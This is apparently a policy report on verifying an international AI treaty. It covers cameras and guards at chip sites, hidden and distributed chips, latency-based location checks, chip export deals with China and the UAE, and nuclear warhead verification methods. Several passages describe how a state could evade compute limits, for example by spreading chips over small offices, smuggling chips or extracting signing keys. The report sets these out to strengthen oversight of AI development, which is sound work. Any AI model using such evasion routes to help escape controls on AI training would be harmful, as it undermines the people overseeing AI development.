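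Slow links also do little to prevent training that mostly consists of producing text. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model may write thousands of attempted solutions for every small correction to its parameters. Pods could write these attempts and send them out through their slow links, just as they would send answers to customers, while a few chips elsewhere made the corrections. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with models that write training data for other models. As developers rely more on such methods, slow links will prevent less of the training that matters.

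### Who guards the cameras

Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips. Cameras are also hardware that the other side may not trust. A might feed B old pictures if it supplies the cameras, while cameras supplied by B might record A's screens or contain a hidden transmitter.

A does not have to trust B's camera if A can control what the camera sees and where the pictures go. B could bring ten identical cameras and let A choose one to install and several to take apart. The camera could send its pictures by cable to a room at the site, where B's inspectors could watch them but not copy them. Both sides can understand this arrangement much more easily than a chip with 80 billion transistors.

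If the two sides still could not agree on a camera, they could use human guards. Guarding one door around the clock takes about five people, so a hundred large sites with four doors each would need some 2,000 guards from each side. That is expensive, but the chips inside are worth far more. Cameras mainly save labour in this plan, so it could go ahead without agreement on them.

The IAEA has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Its experience in Iran shows that they work only while the host allows it. Iran began withholding recordings in 2021 and removed 27 cameras the following year. The agency knew at once that the cameras were gone, but not what happened afterwards. An AI treaty could require that chips stay off after any such gap in monitoring until inspectors have counted them again.

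### Chips missed at the start

Guards can only watch chips that somebody has found. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, and the buyers are unlikely to have kept honest records. Hidden chips are a serious weakness because the treaty's limit is only 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed in the treaty, 100 hidden H100s, far too few for satellites to find, could exceed it in about four months.

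Some earlier proposals would have monitored only new chips, on the grounds that these would soon greatly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They want governments to start tracing chips before the treaty takes effect and to buy them from owners who come forward. In November 2025, MIRI replied to the objection that member states would cheat, arguing that the treaty would make large secret projects hard. The argument is more convincing for a project with 100,000 chips than for one with 100.

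A state might not need a group above the limit. It could put 15 H100s, too few to require registration, in each of 20 ordinary offices and connect them over the internet. If the slow connections reduced their efficiency to a third, the 300 chips would still reach 10²⁴ operations in about four months. The treaty forbids using them together, but an inspector who visited one office might see nothing wrong.

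MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discussed this gap in the original definition of a group, which counted only computing power. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommended adding a memory limit, along with chip tracking, whistleblowing and searches of financial records. The draft now limits a group's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a group at the limit can hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. This makes it harder to spread a very large model over many small groups, but still leaves room for quite capable models.

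Private groups pose a smaller threat than governments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that training over the internet was growing about twentyfold a year, but that the people doing it were unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade. A government, however, could buy the chips and assign them to its own offices.

### Military sites and inspections at short notice

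Armies and intelligence agencies also have large groups of AI chips and will not want foreign inspectors near them. The treaty therefore allows special rules for sensitive sites, with fewer visits and more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites might seem unfair.

This exception has a more basic problem. If access can make up for missing technology, sites that allow less access need better technology. The treaty would therefore rely most on monitoring devices at the sites where each government is least willing to trust the other's devices. If the governments could not agree on a device, a military site would have to admit inspectors or switch off its chips. Exempting a small number of military chips would not work either, because even 100 are enough to break the limit.

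The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access. A host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. This would be enough to count chips or confirm that they are off, but not to determine what running chips are computing, which needs other methods.

The treaty would require a state to admit inspectors to undeclared sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the whole governing council would have to agree to each inspection. The council would at first consist only of the US and China, so China could veto an inspection if the US suspected it of hiding a data centre.

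Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. An AI treaty with two leading members could more simply let each demand a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot refuse. This might not be enough, since no country has ever demanded such an inspection under the chemical treaty. As the draft stands, a veto would at least give the other side reason to suspect that something is wrong.

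### Whether governments would accept it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to create that will, and that any country that builds superintelligence endangers all the others. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher conceded that although past treaties show that its measures are not entirely new, they do not show that it would be easy.

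*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that such agreements need, and compares plans for international control of AI with the failed attempts to control atomic energy. In 1946 the US proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors throughout its industry, and objected that the US would keep its bombs until the system was working. The draft AI treaty would require similar sacrifices. The US would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and China would have to open its data centres and chip factories to Americans.

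Another clause may be even harder to accept. It lets members sabotage another member's data centres, or attack them as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. The target would have promised in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues note that states might do this anyway and that an explicit rule could prevent abuse. They also suggest that a treaty could simply not mention the matter, which would probably make it easier to sign.

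Some critics worry about countries that stay outside the treaty. MIRI replied in November 2025 that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter AI projects in those countries. This is plausible for countries that must import their chips, but only if both the US and China join the coalition.

Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to commit in stages. They would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 would belong near the beginning.

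Waiting would make the treaty harder to verify, however. The draft treats running a model as much less dangerous than training one, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence. This is no longer a safe assumption. Once models can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to check what running models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more intrusive controls. Without them, inspectors could be sure only about chips that were switched off.

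## Chips sold on condition of monitoring by the seller's side

Some buyers already accept a milder form of the foreign control that rivals fear. In these asymmetric deals (grade 2), the seller trusts a chip's reports because one of its own companies designed the chip. The buyer cannot rule out hidden functions but accepts that risk to get the computing power.

The United States has offered AI chips to both China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2025. The UAE accepted the chips and American oversight. The Chinese government grew suspicious before Washington had required any monitoring, and told many companies not to buy them.

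### Working out where a chip is

The seller usually wants to know first whether anyone has moved a chip to a country that is not allowed to have it. Satellite positioning works badly indoors and is easy to fake, so many proposals check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies to a message.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
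3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply together have covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs some time to sign.

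Suppose the server is in Abu Dhabi. The nearest Chinese territory is about 2,400 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond limit would rule out China but not Tehran, which is about 1,300 km away. A 4-millisecond limit would rule out Tehran too.

A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Abu Dhabi could then sign for a chip that is working in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security issue. The seller also relies on its server's position and clock, but it can check those itself.

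The buyer also worries that the location software might send out more than a signature, or that the seller might later add an off-switch in an update or hide a command in the "random" number. The buyer could block a command hidden in the number by placing its own computer in front of the chip to scramble the number with a second one. It would then reveal the second number so that the seller could still check the signature. But a command could also be hidden in the updates and customers' requests that the chip has to receive.

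Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software of this type, which customers could choose to install. The software can help a seller find smuggled chips, but it can't show who is using a chip that has stayed where it should be.

### China and the H20

Nvidia made the H20 chip less powerful to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 but told Nvidia in July that it would allow sales again. Meanwhile, in May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. On 23 July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea.

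On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and hand over documents. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. These denials could not settle the matter, because no inspection of finished chips could confirm them. News outlets reported that month that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, which probably made Nvidia's denials less believable.

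In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. By November they had reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

China probably had other reasons to discourage H20 purchases besides fear of backdoors. Every H20 a Chinese company bought was a lost sale for Huawei, and refusing a weakened chip might persuade Washington to offer a better one. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. China at first held up H200 imports at customs and told companies to buy only what they needed, but in late January 2026 it reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies.

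More sales may have followed. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported on documents showing that the Trump administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. The approvals do not show how many of those chips China let in, but the Chinese government has been willing to accept some American chips for commercial use while keeping them out of its own data centres.

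### American rules in December 2026

The US rule on H200 sales relies mostly on checks before the chips leave. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, replaced a presumption of refusal with a decision on each application in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the US. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

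The US government wants the laboratory to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. But the Chinese government sees an extra stop in the United States, where someone could tamper with the chips.

The listing of remote users addresses a gap in location checks. A chip may be in Malaysia, where its owner declared it, while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. A second US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also addresses remote use. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

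The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by renting 500 chips in each of ten linked buildings. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

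To enforce this, the US depends on what cloud companies know about their customers and will disclose. A Chinese company could rent the chips through a foreign firm it secretly controls, and the chips' monitoring data would look normal.

Congress may go further. Support for stricter controls grew in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills lawmakers were promoting, including the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main bill would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China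 of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's, but the H200 would remain available case by case.

Beijing had already denounced the plan to put chip controls into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If location checks become law, the Chinese regulator will know, rather than suspect, that American chips can transmit information about their owners.

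### What the UAE accepted

The UAE's deal began with a framework it agreed with the US in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the local technology group G42, that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the framework allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42.

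American officials worried that China might gain access to the chips through G42, which had once worked closely with Chinese suppliers. G42 began phasing out Chinese hardware in 2023. It also created a set of security and compliance rules, which it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, and said they would govern the American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

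In February 2026 G42 announced a plan for closer monitoring. According to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, G42 would build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centres and provide a continuous view of how the chips were used, which it called a "common operating picture". Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

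The reliability of such a system's records depends on who produces them. If G42's own computers produce them, there is no hardware anchor and the US government has to trust G42. If Nvidia's chips sign them, the chips serve as a hardware anchor. The US government then has to trust Nvidia and the secrecy of the signing keys, but G42 could not easily edit the records.

The closer monitoring was still a plan shortly before the chips arrived. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department account of talks on 26 March. The department promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and described G42's Regulated Technology Environment as already operational. But G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. According to Middle East AI News, the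 first advanced chips reached the UAE in May.

In July the US relaxed its terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies still need one. The rule does not make G42's approval depend on location checks or any particular monitoring system. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the country, and it can still restrict sales for forbidden uses and to forbidden users.

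The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. By then they must become American companies or apply again. An expiry date lets the seller stop supplying a buyer that misbehaves, without any trusted hardware, but unlike an off-switch it doesn't affect the chips the buyer already has.

Critics doubt that monitoring by the seller's side is enough. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected that G42 was getting licence-free access despite reported concerns about technology reaching China. Warren also pointed out that the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought a 49% stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. A seller with commercial or political reasons to keep selling may not examine its monitoring results closely. Harack and colleagues regard misuse after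 the transfer as the main limit on agreements to share chips.

Little computing has been delivered so far compared with the plans. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, were not due to start until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The UAE has been revising the plan for the whole campus since the war with Iran, as The Straits Times reports in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hancock (2026) found in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Gulf governments were worried Washington might approve fewer exports after the turmoil at Nvidia.

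The UAE made a similar bargain in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the US, when it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory in return for access to American nuclear technology. It had no enrichment plants to give up, just as it has no advanced chip industry now.

### The buyer's calculation

Suppose foreign chips are worth 10 more to a state than the best domestic ones, and misuse of remote control over them would cause it a loss of 100. If the state puts the risk of misuse at 5%, the expected loss is 5 and it buys the foreign chips. At 15%, the expected loss is 15 and it refuses. The break-even risk is the advantage divided by the loss, here 10/100, or 10%.

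| Buyer | Advantage of foreign chips | Loss from misuse | Refuses if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner of the seller, with no chips of its own | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Rival with mediocre chips of its own | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The same rival once its chips improve | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Company in the rival state, for commercial work | 10 | 30 | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but they may explain why the UAE and China answered differently. The UAE gains more from American chips because it has no substitute. It already depends on the US for much of its defence, so a hidden off-switch would add less to Washington's power over it.

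They may also explain why Chinese companies want chips that their government distrusts. At a 15% risk, the company in the last row buys while the state in the second row refuses. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing abroad before Washington tightened its rules. Their models and data would be on foreign chips in a foreign building, where they would be at least as exposed as on an H20 in Shanghai. A ban limited to state-funded data centres also fits this pattern, because misuse would do the most damage there.

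A state loses less by refusing monitored chips when its domestic chips are better. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to training on Nvidia's. By December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. If progress like this cuts the advantage of American chips from 10 to 4, a state that would have bought them at a 5% risk will refuse.

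Live traffic (answering users' requests) is easier to move to new hardware than training a large model. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The advantage of American chips has therefore probably shrunk more for running models than for training them, and an American offer limited to training might still tempt Beijing.

Domestic chips can also have the opposite effect, because a buyer with good chips of its own can move urgent work to them if the foreign ones stop, and so loses less from a shutdown. If the loss fell from 100 to 40 as the advantage fell from 10 to 4, the dividing line would still be 10%. Spare chips do not help with secrets, which are lost once a chip has leaked them.

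Export controls keep the best chips away from a rival, but they also give the rival's companies a reason to improve domestic chips, which will never send monitoring data to the seller. Selling more chips would preserve the seller's influence for longer but would add to the computing power that the seller wants to limit.

### Can two one-way deals bind equals?

The UAE deal gives Washington information about data centres in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE has no means of checking what American companies do in Texas. China would be very unlikely to accept an AI limit on those terms, but the two countries could try a deal in each direction, with Chinese data centres running on Nvidia chips that report to Washington and American ones on Huawei chips that report to Beijing.

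Each government would then receive reports from chips its own industry had made. Neither would have to trust reports from the other side's hardware, so the arrangement would stay at grade 2 and still be mutual. It would also discourage misuse. Suppose one state could gain 60 by switching off the other's chips but would lose 100 if the other responded in kind. The victim could still retaliate after losing its chips, because any ordinary computer can send the short command that switches off a chip, and the attacker would end up 40 worse off.

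But each state would also have chips of its own. If half of China's computing ran on Nvidia chips and half on Huawei's, the reports to Washington would cover only the Nvidia half, and China could carry out a forbidden training run on the Huawei chips. The exchange could verify a national limit only if both states ran nearly all their large-scale AI on the rival's chips and either gave up their own chips, switched them off or opened them to inspectors.

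This would be very expensive, particularly for the US, because American companies would have to replace their chips with worse ones from Huawei that the US government suspects are used for spying. Huawei's equipment at Horinger needs about 60% more power than H100s for the same work, and the company could not supply nearly enough chips.

Secret stockpiles would also weaken retaliation as a safeguard, because a state with a large hidden reserve of its own chips would lose much less from a mutual shutdown. If its loss fell from 100 to 50, the attack that would have left it 40 worse off would leave it 10 better off. Even a state with no plans to attack would want a reserve in case the other side attacked. The exchange would therefore give both governments a motive to hide chips, which is the hardest violation to detect.

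Each side would also need guards around its chips abroad to stop the host from extracting the keys. But a state that admits foreign guards can have its own chips counted without buying any from its rival.

A much smaller exchange is more plausible. Each country could install, say, 1,000 of the other's chips in a separate building and use them only for agreed work, such as running safety tests on models it is willing to expose. A shutdown would do little harm, and neither side would put anything secret on the machines. Each could trust the results from its own chips abroad if guards protected the keys, but it would learn nothing about the millions of chips elsewhere in the other country.

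## Nuclear warhead inspection without trusted electronics

Since the late 1980s, nuclear weapons experts have tried to build an instrument that two rivals could both trust to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Agreements to dismantle warheads would need one, because otherwise the owner could take apart dummies and keep its weapons. An inspector could check by opening the container, but that would reveal how the weapon works, which every nuclear power keeps secret. Revealing the design to an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons would also violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

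Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons, which inspectors could measure through the container. But a full measurement reveals too much, because an expert could use it to work out how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. Inspectors therefore need an instrument that takes the measurement but shows them only whether the object passed.

### Authentication and certification

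The inspector has to confirm that the instrument shows the true result, a process that arms control specialists call authentication. The owner has to confirm that the instrument leaks nothing, which is called certification. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an instrument that satisfied both sides at once.

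It is fairly easy to build an instrument that satisfies one side. If the inspector builds it, the inspector will trust the result, but the warhead's owner may suspect that it stores or transmits the measurement. If the owner builds it, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that makes it accept a dummy warhead as real.

Letting both sides examine the instrument does not quite solve this. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that each side will want to examine it last, because whoever has it last could tamper with it. Once the instrument has measured a real warhead, the warhead's owner will be reluctant to let the inspector take the instrument away.

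The owner insists on complete confidence that no secret will get out, while the inspector has to settle for what specialists call "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron gave two reasons why their positions are more equal than this suggests. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so a country that abuses its position as owner can expect the same treatment when it sends its own inspectors. Either side can also refuse to use an instrument it does not like.

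### A red or a green light

Most attempts have used an information barrier, a system that keeps the measurement inside a closed unit and shows only pass or fail. Some barriers check whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Early information barriers were complicated. American researchers built one for a joint project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA that ran from 1996 to 2002. It checked six properties and used five computers, and an inspector who wanted to rule out a hidden switch would have had to understand all five.

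In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began to develop a simpler one. It was the first time a country with nuclear weapons had worked on this problem with a country without them. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes the device. The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a copy. A detector recorded the energies of gamma rays coming from a container, and a battery-powered unit compared them with those of the declared material. The unit then showed a green or a red light and deleted the data.

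The two countries designed the device together so that both could trust its result, which was a single coloured light. They used ordinary commercial parts and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the owner to swap any module for another and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, the inspector could still examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

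The two countries tried out the device in an exercise at a Norwegian site in June 2009. They exchanged roles to avoid spreading real secrets. Norwegians played the nuclear power "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors used the device four times as the bomb moved through the site, and the light was green each time. Between measurements they relied on seals with glitter glued to them. The random glitter pattern was hard to copy, so they could compare photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

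The inspectors were highly confident that the objects Torland had declared had passed through the whole process, but they could not confirm that Odin had been a bomb. The green light showed only that the container held the declared material, and a lump of that material in a tin would also have turned the light green. Specialists call this the initialization problem. The Torland hosts let the inspectors read parts of Odin's service history, but an owner can easily forge such documents.

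The exercise also left out the hardest part of the trust problem, which is authenticating the equipment. Torland supplied everything used in its secure area, and the inspectors only pretended to have authenticated it. Torland also had too few staff to watch everyone, so some inspectors were able to take measurements unsupervised.

### Drawing copies at random

An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 was deliberately more confrontational. The British, now the hosts, insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, but let the Norwegian inspectors choose at random which seals to use and check afterwards that the seals were secure. The UK-Norway Initiative's slides on the exercise, *The United Kingdom* (2012), describe random selection as partial compensation for the hosts' control of the equipment. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence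 in the results, partly because the hosts had told them so little about the building and the container.

The same method could work for whole instruments. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues set out the procedure in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. The owner presents several copies that it says are identical. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes another home, where experts can spend months dismantling it. The copy used for the measurement stays with the owner, so no secrets leave the site.

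Suppose the owner presents ten copies and has secretly rigged five. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home an unrigged one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. No other number of rigged copies gives the owner better odds. Half the time, the inspector takes home a rigged copy and discovers the fraud. If the inspector takes home three copies instead of one, the owner's best chance of success falls to 13%.

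These odds hold only if experts would recognise a rigged copy and nobody alters the chosen copy before the measurement. The second condition is hard to guarantee because the chosen copy is in the owner's building. MacArthur and colleagues therefore warned that random selection changes the authentication problem rather than solving it. The inspector gets more time to examine one copy, but has to guard another in a foreign country.

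Britain and Norway later adapted their barrier to real plutonium. It checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed level, as it would be in weapons material. They tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of hundreds of grams. They also wrote the software twice, once in a modern programming language and once in the processor's basic instructions, to see which version an inspector could check more easily. But their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

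### A processor from the 1970s

At Princeton University, Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for an expert to check completely. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many.

Old processors are so slow and have so little memory that a hidden program would have hardly any room. They were also made decades before the inspection instruments existed, so nobody could have planned to use them to sabotage a warhead inspection. The 6502 is also unusually well understood. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits, drawn a complete diagram and built a working replica from individual transistors.

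Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards, one to power a standard gamma-ray detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. Their program is only about 4,000 bytes long. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the number in each group, *M*, with the number in the template, *T*, and calculates a score by adding up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over all 12 groups. For example, if the template has 20,000 gamma rays in a group and the object produces 20,400, that group adds 400²/20,000 = 8 to the score. A high score means the object does not match the template.

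The test used radioactive cobalt as the reference object and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. Each object was measured 150 times, and their scores were clearly separate. The old computer could therefore tell a fake from the reference object, at least with laboratory sources.

An inspector would still have to confirm that the processor was an old 6502 and not a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggested using high-resolution X-rays to compare it with the known design, or finding a way to prove its age. The other parts would need checking too. The template is another weakness because it contains secret information that somebody has to store safely between inspections. Kütt and Glaser considered putting it on punched cards, which both sides could at least see and lock away.

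### Cancelling out the secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the instrument never records the secret. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on simple objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

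The inspection uses glass tubes filled with a gel that contains thousands of tiny liquid droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. A tube exposed to neutrons twice holds the bubbles from both exposures. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could rig.

An inspection would go roughly as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a neutron beam that would produce, say, 1,000 bubbles in each tube if nothing stood in the way.
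2. The owner privately measures how many neutrons get through a warhead at each tube's position. It then preloads a fresh set of tubes with the missing bubbles. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the owner preloads 600.
3. The owner prepares one set of tubes for each warhead under inspection and one for a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead.
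4. Each warhead stands between the beam and its tubes. Both sides measure the strength of the beam, each with its own counter.
5. They count the bubbles together. If the warheads are the same, every tube has about 1,000.

The table gives an example with three tubes.

| Tube | Preloaded bubbles | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,150 |
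| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 400 | 850 |

The inspector learns nothing about the design of a genuine warhead, because the totals are the same as if the beam had passed through empty air. The inspector can identify the dummy because its totals differ from these in tubes A and C.

Real counts vary by chance, and this variation could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the owner could put exactly 600 bubbles into tube A every time, only the other 400 would vary, by about 20. After many inspections, the inspector could work out the 400 from the size of the variation. The owner avoids this by also using a neutron beam to preload the tubes, so the 600 varies by chance too. The total then varies by about 32, however it divides between the preload and the warhead.

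An owner presenting dummy warheads could preload tubes to match them, but would not know which tubes the inspector would put behind the reference warhead. Suppose the owner presents one genuine reference and nine identical dummies, with nine sets of tubes preloaded for the dummies and one for the reference. The inspector has a one in ten chance of giving the reference its matching set. Philippe and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. The owner therefore escapes detection 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. Over three independent rounds, that chance falls to 0.7%. Cheating could also expose the owner's secrets, because a mismatch leaves a partial picture of the warhead's design in the tubes.

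### Cubes of steel and aluminium

In the experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Philippe and colleagues represented the warheads with patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. Steel blocks more neutrons than aluminium, so each pattern casts a different shadow. They placed seven tubes in a row behind the cubes, a little over a metre from a neutron source. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and they summed ten exposures per pattern, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per tube.

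They compared one matching pattern and four altered ones with the reference. The score in the table measures how much the seven tubes differed from the expected total. A matching object would score about 7 on average.

| Inspected pattern | Score | Chance that a matching object would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
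| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily detected three of the four fakes and showed nothing unusual for the matching pattern. The remaining fake was borderline and would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only objects with a chance below 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommended a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

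The experiment was much simpler than a real warhead inspection. The cubes contained no nuclear material, and the team used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. In a real inspection, the inspector would choose among several angles and energies, so that a fake could not pass by imitating the warhead from only one side. The inspector would also need a genuine warhead as the reference. One option is for the inspector to select a missile on active duty and use its warhead, since a country is unlikely to arm such missiles with dummies.

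*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that hid the secret differently, by passing neutrons through both the object and a filter of undisclosed composition, so that inspectors could measure only the two together. The researchers calculated that one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would be enough to hide the warhead's contents.

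An information barrier is grade 3, because both sides have to trust the same electronics. The bubble method comes close to grade 1. Both sides use the same tubes, but the inspector can take a random selection home to test, and each side measures the beam with its own counter.

### What treaties counted instead

No nuclear treaty has used any of these instruments to confirm that an object is a warhead. Negotiators avoided the need to do so by limiting missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large and much less secret than warheads. The 1987 treaty on land-based missiles, for example, required both countries to destroy the missiles but let them keep the warheads.

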